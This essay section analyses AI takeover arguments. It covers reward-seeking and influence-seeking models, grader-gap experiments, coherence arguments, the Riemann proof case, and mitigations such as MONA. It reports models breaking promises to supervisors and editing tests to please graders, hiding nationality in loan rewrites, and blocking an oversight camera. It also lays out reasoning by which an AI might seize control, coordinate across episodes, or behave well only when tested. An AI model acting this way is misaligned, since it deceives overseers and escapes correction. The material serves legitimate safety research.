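Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, describes the standard reward-seeker as an AI that wants only high reward on the current episode. An episode is a set of actions that share a reward, so it may be shorter or longer than a conversation. For example, if a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for admitting its mistakes, the admission is a new episode. If one reward depends on work from many conversations, all of them belong to the same episode.

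This limit reduces what the agent can gain by seizing power. Suppose a single reward between 0 and 1 arrives at the end of the episode, and the agent expects 0.8 from honest work. Seizing power can then add at most 0.2, compared with the 200,000 units that control of the signal was worth to the agent with a million steps ahead of it. Like the guard invited to join a plot, the agent should try only if it is more than 80% confident of success, but it must also finish before the reward arrives. After that it has no reward left to protect, so a greenhouse agent that receives its score at dawn would gain nothing from a flood wall that takes a month to build.

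The agent would also prefer an easier method to a takeover. If putting a candle under the thermometer gave it a 99% chance of full reward, it would seize power only if that were more than 99% likely to succeed. A takeover makes sense for this agent only when the episode is long enough and no less drastic method works nearly as well.

The likelihood of a takeover depends partly on how long the model believes an episode lasts. Redwood Research considers a takeover unlikely if the model receives its reward as soon as it finishes a modest job, such as building one training environment, but much more plausible if the model regards its whole period of use as one long episode.

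A model could come to have an even narrower motive and care only about the return on its present action, because training with rewards at several points strengthens each action according to the return that follows it. Taking over the world in one action would be close to impossible. An *influence-seeker*, by contrast, wants its present motives to keep shaping what the model does in use, and would give up reward to achieve this. It is harder to detect, and its interests last at least as long as the model is in use.

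Short episodes don't completely rule out a takeover, because models in different episodes could work together. An AI that gained power could go back and reward the earlier episodes that had helped it, using very little of its resources. A model that expected this might help with a plan even if its own episode would end before the plan was finished.

### Cheap to satisfy, but not necessarily safe

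Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers any AI system that wants to perform well in training and evaluation, or to be the model that developers choose to use. Such systems would be less dangerous than schemers in several ways. People could give many of them nearly everything they want using few resources, since a high reward is just a number to send. They would also be selfish, so a model would report another copy of itself for cheating if the report earned a reward.

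Reward-seekers would probably also be easy to notice at first. A schemer can wait for years, but a reward-seeker can act only in the current episode, so some of its attempts to gain reward should be clumsy. Developers could run what Mallen calls an honest test, giving a model real control over its own training inside an isolated computer. In theory, a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum even if it knew that the developers would then not release it, whereas an influence-seeker would behave well. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training against the results may favour motives that are harder to detect or teach the model to distrust such offers.

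A very capable reward-seeker might still take control to guarantee a reward that people would have given it anyway. Mallen calls this "outcome enforcement". He shares some of the scepticism that wanting reward on one episode could motivate an AI to take over the entire world, but argues that people are unpredictable and that a strong enough system might find force more reliable than their continued cooperation.

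The reply holds only for a system that is very sure of winning, because a system that people already reward well has little to gain from a fight. Rewarding a system generously would therefore protect people much better from a moderately capable reward-seeker than from an overwhelmingly powerful one. Mallen holds roughly this view, since he expects the danger of outcome enforcement to come late.

He also doubts that a system strong enough to take over would still be a reward-seeker. A deployed model may receive no rewards, and if it notices this, it has to work out what its old aim now requires. It might behave as though it were still in training, fall back on other motives, or reflect and arrive at something new. If one copy adopted an ambitious long-term goal, it would have a reason to spread that goal to other copies through shared files or memory, while a copy that wanted only its current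 reward would have much less reason to spread anything. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is speculative, but it is one way a dangerous motive could replace a harmless-looking one after the developers have finished testing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs cause its behaviour.

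If a prompt states the grader's preferences, a model may disbelieve an odd claim, or recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, decided that a prompt contrasting the grader's preferences with users' preferences was a test, and submitted the code that users were said to prefer. The researchers therefore trained models further on invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that treated a false claim as true, using about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so that a model could not just copy the behaviour.

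A change in behaviour would still be ambiguous if the documents covered only the grader. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. To prevent this, the researchers set the grader against somebody else and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is then

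rate of *f* when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of *f* when users prefer it and the grader doesn't.

If the first copy used the style in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap.

The main tests used four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. The researchers chose three matters of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They set the grader's preference against users' preferences, and also against those of OpenAI's leadership and the requirements of an invented European Union law, which they expected to carry little weight. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later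 checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones.

The rise probably wasn't just a result of later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, because their responses to conflicts between users, leadership and the law should then have grown as well, and those changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some longer ones, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

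Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
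| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The switch in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the main change was the fall to 9% when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

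In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it gave up, so it made the promise and broke it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes an even plainer case with no special documents. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

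The researchers then applied the method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one question of style, the average grader gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after. Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that it had internalised the training less. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating seems to have come with a broader concern for what graders want.

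To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified which of the three each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

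This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seekers, but the rise during training comes from a single run, and safety training might have changed the result. The tasks were mostly short. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, so if another model showed no gap, it would be unclear whether the model or the method was responsible.

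### Signs of grader awareness

Models also think about graders without any invented documents. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their written reasoning, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. Reading only the written reasoning would therefore have missed some of this behaviour.

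Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models. Højmark and colleagues summarise the findings from its 2026 system cards, which are its reports on models' abilities and safety tests. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. Anthropic also monitored the network's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

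The result for Claude Fable 5 is more informative. Its internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to exploit. During training, this difference grew, and so did the model's unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Its awareness of the grader had therefore been helping it earn reward, and Mallen and Shlegeris would expect training to strengthen awareness that helps in this way.

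A model can understand how it is scored without pursuing the score, just as a student can know what the examiners look for and still care about the subject. Even a model whose only goal was to be helpful would do better in training if it understood the scoring.

### From a grader's approval to reward for ever

The o3 results concern a grader's verdict, while the signal premise is about the reward signal. A model that breaks a promise to pass its tests still passes them by finishing the task. Turner would count a system as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward without the task over the task without reward. His prediction would fail only if someone showed that ordinary training had produced a system that does this more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tries to influence the signal. The model that answered 4 gave up what the user wanted for the grader's approval,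 but it did not try to change how the grader worked. An honest test would come much closer to settling whether trained systems pursue reward.

The measurements also don't show why a model pleases its grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or want approval so that developers won't change its other goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The difference would matter a great deal if the grader lost its power over the model, because only a model that valued approval for its own sake would still have a reason to seek it.

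The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these experiments tested whether a model would give up reward now for more reward in a later episode, let alone guard its reward for a million years. The training method doesn't obviously favour such patience. It strengthens an action according to the rewards in that action's own episode, so it would tend to weaken any habit of sacrificing those rewards for the sake of later episodes.

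A long-term interest in reward could still arise by accident, through reflection, or because developers kept removing the reward-seekers that were easy to catch. Longer tasks could also create part of the danger without changing the model's motive. A model that pursues only a high score on its current task has little use for power if the task takes an hour, but power might be useful to it if the task takes a year.

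## Whether the scenario requires unrealistic agency

The agency premise requires a system that plans far ahead and chooses its actions to maximise one quantity. Aiming for a high score on a year-long task is too limited to meet it. Critics often call such a system unrealistic, but for different reasons. Some say that a machine clever enough to take over would understand what people wanted from it. Others say that a capable system need not maximise one quantity, that useful AI can be a set of limited services, or that real models are too erratic to pursue a goal for long. Any of these objections could be true even if the others were false.

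### A clever machine would know what people meant

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that intelligence includes the ability to work out what a speaker intends and to balance conflicting aims, so engineers would not have to add these abilities separately. If he is right, a machine intelligent enough to turn the Earth into paperclips would also understand that nobody had asked for that.

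The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made the objection more precise. The mathematician Olle Häggström describes and disputes their version in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). On their account, the usual argument for catastrophe has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be outside human control. The second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

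Müller and Cannon think the word "intelligence" changes meaning between these premises. An AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, meaning abilities that match or exceed ours in every relevant area. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving any given goal. Ethical reasoning is one of the relevant areas, so a generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goal and realise that making paperclips does not justify using up a planet.

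Müller and Cannon use the example of a superintelligent program that plays Go. People who fear such a program readily imagine it concluding that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also conclude that killing everyone is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

Häggström replies that the program could certainly consider these ideas. To change its goal, however, it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard before the change is its original goal. A paperclip machine evaluating whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would nearly always keep its current goal. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine takes up conservation,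 and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then switch because switching leads to more paperclips.

He also says that "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for the Go program, because the program's utility is games won. This is less convincing, since it settles a moral question by choosing a definition. Dung makes a better argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, which is that a superintelligence might give the best possible answers to moral questions, and even write excellent ethics papers, without having any motive to act on those answers.

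Some philosophers would deny that this is possible. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right has some motive to do it. If a superintelligence could also discover moral truths, it seems that it would have to be motivated to act morally. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, and about 41% towards internalism. But internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not really made the judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

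The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more empirical version of the objection. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that an AI could not easily lose the second ability without losing some of the first. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only whether clever machines with bad goals are possible, not how often training would produce them. Dung points out that developers can train systems to excel at almost any reward function, including a game score that the system collects by going round in circles. He leaves open whether almost any reward function could also produce the broad competence of a superintelligence. His example also assumes that the reward function determines the system's goal, which Turner denies.

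Pinker's objection is weakest against the reward version of the argument, which doesn't assume that the AI misunderstands its designers. An agent that puts a sheet of paper in front of its camera may know what they wanted. OpenAI's o3 showed the same gap between knowing what people want and doing it, on a small scale, when it cheated on tasks but could say, if asked, that users would not have approved.

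### Whether capable agents have to maximise something

Many writers on AI risk expect capable systems to become maximisers even if no one designs them that way. Their main reason is a family of *coherence arguments*, which try to show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will hurt itself by its own standards.

The simplest of these is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers tomatoes to peppers, peppers to cucumbers, and cucumbers to tomatoes, and will pay a penny to exchange any of these for one it likes better. It starts with a cucumber, which it exchanges for a pepper, then a tomato, then a cucumber again. It is back where it started but three pence poorer, and a trader could repeat this until the agent ran out of money. An agent can protect itself by giving up its circular preferences.

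In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent satisfies this condition and three others. It must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences between gambles must fit together in two technical ways. There is then some function u, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the highest value of

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. The coherence argument adds that an agent that breaks any of the conditions is open to a sure loss, that highly capable agents avoid sure losses, and that highly capable agents will therefore act as expected utility maximisers.

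The theorem is sound, but it doesn't include the claim about sure losses. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, argued that no theorem establishes this claim in general, and that its weakest point is the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options.

Suppose an agent prefers a healthy tomato plant to one with a broken stem, but has no preference between either of them and a pepper plant. This is a gap in its preferences, not a tie, because if it valued the healthy tomato plant and the pepper plant equally, it would prefer the pepper plant to the broken tomato plant. A trader might get the agent to swap its healthy tomato plant for the pepper plant, then the pepper plant for the broken tomato plant, leaving it worse off. But the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the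 healthy tomato plant, it refuses the broken one, so it avoids the sure loss without having to fill the gap in its preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent like this could often do better by its own standards if it committed in advance to filling the gaps in its preferences, which would make it behave like a maximiser. Their argument gives some agents a reason to become more coherent, but it doesn't show that they would notice this reason or that training would produce agents that act on it.

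Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised a different problem in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Almost any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if its utility is 1 for every history of the universe in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 for every other history. That robot has no reason to acquire more resources. Predicting that an agent will seek resources requires knowing that its utility depends on something resources can increase, such as the number of paperclips or the reward it will receive. The money-pump argument doesn't provide that information, because it only concerns whether an agent's preferences are consistent with each other.

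### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that coherence arguments identify a real pressure on agents but asks how strong it is. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are too hard. She imagines a range of *pseudo-agents*, systems that push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it. The range starts with a thermostat, continues with one that also works the windows, and much later reaches one that buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

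A system can be useful without being the kind of agent that would build the mining empire. Grace describes a household robot made of a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". Its designers could arrange the rules so that it reliably tidied the house. It would not discover strange new ways to tidy, and unless some rule made it reflect on itself, it would be under no pressure to become more coherent. Similarly, a greenhouse program that had only learned to turn on the heater when the temperature fell below 20 degrees would get plenty of reward without ever fitting a second heater.

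Even an agent that tries to correct itself may not become a maximiser. Grace gives the example of one that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. Grace suspects that most corrections would do better than this, but says she doesn't know.

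Grace also doubts that buyers would want the most agent-like systems. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If near-maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to choose much less agent-like systems. This argument is good to the extent that the customer bears the damage. Grace concedes that some of the harm would fall on other people, so the market would probably supply more agency than is good for society. A company might also buy a system that worked well for years and learn only later how far ahead it had been planning.

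Coherence arguments therefore do not prove that advanced AI will satisfy the agency premise. Their failure weakens the rest of the case less, because the reward-maximiser is coherent by definition and the mathematics of its choices is the same whether it arose from the pressure Grace describes, from training, or from deliberate design.

### AI as a set of services

Eric Drexler developed an alternative to the single all-purpose agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to look more like an economy of services, each doing a particular job with limited resources and time. One service might design a chip, another test the design and a third look for safety problems. Drexler argued that together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including develop new services, without any one of them having a goal for the future of the world.

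Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put more weight on how people deploy AI. They distinguish what a system can do from the power its users give it, and expect institutions to hand over that power slowly. They argue that an AI would have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones. A system that took instructions too literally, like the paperclip machine, would fail those earlier tests.

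One reply is that customers want systems that can work for a long time without help, and companies now supply them. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of its work on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The successful group of roughly 10,000 agents, running at once, reached a proposed solution after 88 hours. They spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If all the agents ran throughout the 88 hours, that is about a hundred years of agent time. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) says that people can now leave Anthropic's Claude unsupervised on a computer "for weeks at a time".

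These figures rule out the idea that useful AI will always be a tool that answers one question and waits for the next. They are weaker evidence against Drexler's picture of many limited services. Different groups of agents explored different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, and a separate tool, Codex, combined what the groups had learned. The whole operation was enormous, but it was close to Drexler's picture, and it ended when it had produced a checked proof.

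How long a system runs is a poor guide to how far ahead it plans. A thermostat can run for thirty years without planning. METR's time horizon measures the length of the jobs a model can complete, not how much weight it gives to what happens after they end. But a long job does require some planning, because the system has to avoid interruptions and save its work. A system with a month to finish would also have more use for spare computers than one with an hour.

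A system made of limited parts does not have to be limited as a whole, either. If one service chooses the projects, a second raises the money and a third does the work, the company that runs them could pursue a single quantity for decades even though none of the services does. Drexler's design keeps people in charge of choosing projects, but whether they remain in charge depends partly on competition between companies.

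Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong argument about a system that misunderstands its orders, since early tests should expose it. Those tests are less useful against a system that knows it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, as a patient reward-maximiser would. An AI can also gain access to the world without being deployed, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### How coherent real models are

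If present models behaved almost at random when they failed, it would be hard to see how training could turn them into machines that pursue one quantity for a million steps. Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is true in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divided a model's errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same each time the model attempts a task, and *variance* is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They defined

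incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose two faulty greenhouse heaters are meant to keep the air at 21 degrees. One always keeps it at 24, while the other keeps it at 18 half the time and at 24 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The steady heater's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0, while the erratic heater is right on average and has an incoherence of 1. An AI that competently pursued the wrong goal would resemble the steady heater.

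Hägele and colleagues repeatedly tested reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, on science questions, coding tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were no more coherent and sometimes less. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step. As the networks grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

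The researchers therefore expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. They add that this makes it relatively more important to study reward hacking and badly specified goals during training, so the gap between what training rewards and what developers intend still matters.

The measure is a ratio, so a model can become more incoherent even as both its bias and its variance fall, which limits what the measure can show about the agency premise. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has 1 of each. Incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%. A takeover would require a low enough rate of serious errors over a long plan, whatever the mix of bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging over several attempts, which reduces variance, lowered incoherence, but this isn't possible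 for an action that can't be undone.

*Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), found evidence of greater consistency in models' preferences. The researchers described 500 possible states of the world, repeatedly asked language models to choose between two of them, and tried to fit a single utility function to each model's choices. The fit improved as models became more capable. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer, and the largest models showed them in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When these models answered open-ended questions about which outcome they wanted, they picked the one with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

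The money pump would therefore earn little from the largest models. But their preferences were nothing like a desire to maximise a single quantity. GPT-4o, for example, seemed to value people's lives unequally depending on their country, though nobody had asked it to and no simple goal explains it. The models were also choosing between sentences describing outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether a model would make sacrifices over a long period to bring about the outcome it ranked highest. A person can rank 500 holidays consistently without spending their life trying to take the best one. These results are compatible with those in *The Hot Mess of AI*, since a model might rank outcomes consistently and still pursue them erratically.

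In *BioBlue*, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) ran language models for many steps in simple text simulations. In some, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature. In others, it had to harvest a resource without exhausting it, or balance several goals with diminishing returns. The models usually understood the task and did well at first, but in some runs they began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the others, and they seldom recovered. This pattern doesn't quite match either the steady heater or the erratic one.

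This is the closest thing in the evidence to a bounded instruction turning into an unbounded one, and it appeared in systems that nobody had designed as maximisers. But the models were not maximising their reward, since the simulation penalised them for overshooting the target. It seems more likely that they had picked up a habit of making numbers larger, from training or from their own recent moves, than that they were following a plan. Such a habit could do real damage in a system that managed a budget or a fishery. It would be easier to notice than the patient agent in the argument, because a model acting out of habit would not be trying to look well behaved.

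### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Minsky suggested that a machine given the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources. AI has now helped settle the hypothesis without doing so.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge said he released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). According to his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting. He steered the work towards the corresponding situation for prime numbers, and from there, he wrote, "Claude far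 outpaced me". His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, though Quanta Magazine's account, which Torres summarises, describes months of repeated, expert-guided work.

An earlier attempt had needed much less guidance. In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and the people in charge did little more than encourage it. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros of a particular function (the points where its value is 0) lie where Riemann expected. Claude raised the share of those zeros that mathematicians could prove to lie there from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but it did not prove the hypothesis. Scientific American reported that it tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 more copies of Claude vet its approaches.

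The case supports Drexler and Grace on one point. A system can reach an extremely hard goal that had defeated mathematicians since 1859 without using anything close to a planet's worth of computers and without behaving as a maximiser. When the August attempt failed, Claude handed in a partial result, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it tried to get more computing power to continue. The case also weakens one reason for expecting harm from ambitious requests, which is that some problems are so hard that any machine would have to seize enormous resources before it could solve them.

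We learn much less from it about the machine in the thought experiment. In the version in the web forum LessWrong's entry on the *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the disaster came from the kind of goal the AI had as well as from the difficulty of the mathematics. Claude had a job that could be finished, whereas an agent that maximised the probability of having settled the hypothesis correctly would not regard the job as finished when it found a proof.

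The way the proof was checked shows the difference. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after its release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the vetted statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The communities then declared full confidence and congratulated Alpöge.

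Suppose the remaining chance of a mistake was one in a billion. No mathematician would spend another week on it. A maximiser with no other aim would run another checker if that cut the chance to one in two billion, repeat the check on different hardware in case a cosmic ray had flipped a bit, and then look for ways to protect the records. Each step would gain almost nothing, but the agent would have no better use for its effort. A greenhouse program that stops at "warm enough" differs in the same way from one that builds a flood wall.

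The proof is weak evidence about Claude's motives too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people had begun to wonder whether AI agents might exploit a bug in Lean instead of proving a theorem. He had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. But he and others had spent months finding such bugs and building checkers that would resist them, and the final checks ran on an inert copy of the proof that malicious code could not affect. With checks that hard to fool, a model aiming only to pass them and a model aiming to do mathematics would both have had to find a real proof. Lean also helps with the erratic failures that Hägele and colleagues measured, because a system can discard every attempt that does not pass and try again, which it could not do when trying to take control of a power grid.

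Snider is more hopeful about the same events, arguing that it is fortunate that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. Claude could have persuaded Alpöge to choose an easier problem, or broken into Harvard's mathematics department to look for somebody else's solution, and apparently did neither, though Snider's only evidence that there was no break-in is that nobody reported one. He adds that an AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might be able to do research on a similar scale into what goes on inside neural networks. A commenter doubted this last step, suspecting that lasting control over a superintelligence may be a much harder problem than the Riemann hypothesis, or unsolvable.

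Others took the proof as a warning. Days earlier, the main estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the hypothesis would remain unresolved until 2035. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything a computer can test conclusively, including improvements to AI itself. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, fears that systems good enough to start a rapid cycle of self-improvement may be only months away. If they are right, the capability premise has become more plausible, and sooner than most forecasters expected. The proof has not made the agency premise more plausible. A better test of that premise would be to give a system more computing power than its task needs and an easy way to get more, then see whether it stops when the task is done.

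## Designs that break one of the premises

The argument depends on all five premises, so a design that reliably made one of them false would answer it. Cohen and colleagues discussed several such approaches, and their concerns about each, in their 2022 paper. Most proposals target the agency or signal premise, because those two describe the machine itself, while the other three depend partly on the world around it.

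### Short-sighted agents

An agent that cares only about the next few rewards has little to gain from a takeover. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies this idea to an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximises its reward for the current episode only. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, so the agent has received every reward it cares about before anything it has written can affect the outside world.

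In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead of the agent, and this happens less and less often as the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and they expected it to earn far more.

They also found a gap in their safety argument. The agent might come to believe a proximal model, in which its reward is the number in a certain memory cell. It could then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts something that would alter the cell. To discourage such hypotheses, they gave each world model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs to work out what happens during an episode. Extra memory therefore lowers a model's weight, much as extra program length does in AIXI. A model that tracks the outside world during an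 episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room, so a small enough β should eventually rule it out.

That "should" is an assumption, and the evidence for it is that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues conceded in 2021 that they could make only informal claims about how the agent behaves before then. Nobody could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

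Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a more practical form of short-sightedness at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses only the reward for the action itself:

r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The greenhouse program could earn approval for fitting a second heater if the grower thought it was a good idea, but it would get no reward for the warm nights that followed. Training therefore doesn't reward the program for learning a plan whose benefits the grower can't foresee.

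In the first of three experiments, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the same rewards, MONA produced a model that scored lower on the training measure but whose code did better on the good tests.

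In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, describing an English applicant's finances more harshly than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. Under MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.

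The third used a small grid in which the agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The short-sighted agent pushed in one box, as intended.

MONA depends on approval based on a forecast. When the researchers instead let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the hidden nationality came back. MONA also can't prevent one-step hacks, such as code that recognises the expected tests and prints their answers, and the agent still has a reason to mislead its overseer about its present action. MONA can also make an agent less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played an excellent move that experts first took for a mistake, and an overseer who had to approve each move in advance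 would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems.

Good approval may also be hard to obtain. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the original project's released data that an ordinarily trained network hacked the camera task in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with MONA never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA's approval in that project came from an exact calculation. When Heath replaced the calculation with a trained classifier's judgement, his best agent still never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the drop may be due more to the brief training than to the classifier.

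### Staying close to what people do

A program that only imitates people doesn't maximise anything, so the agency premise is false of it. It also has little reason to become much more capable than the people it imitates. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called *quantilisation*. Let D(a) be the probability that a person would take action a. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q of what a person might do, and picks from it at random:

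Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the best fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

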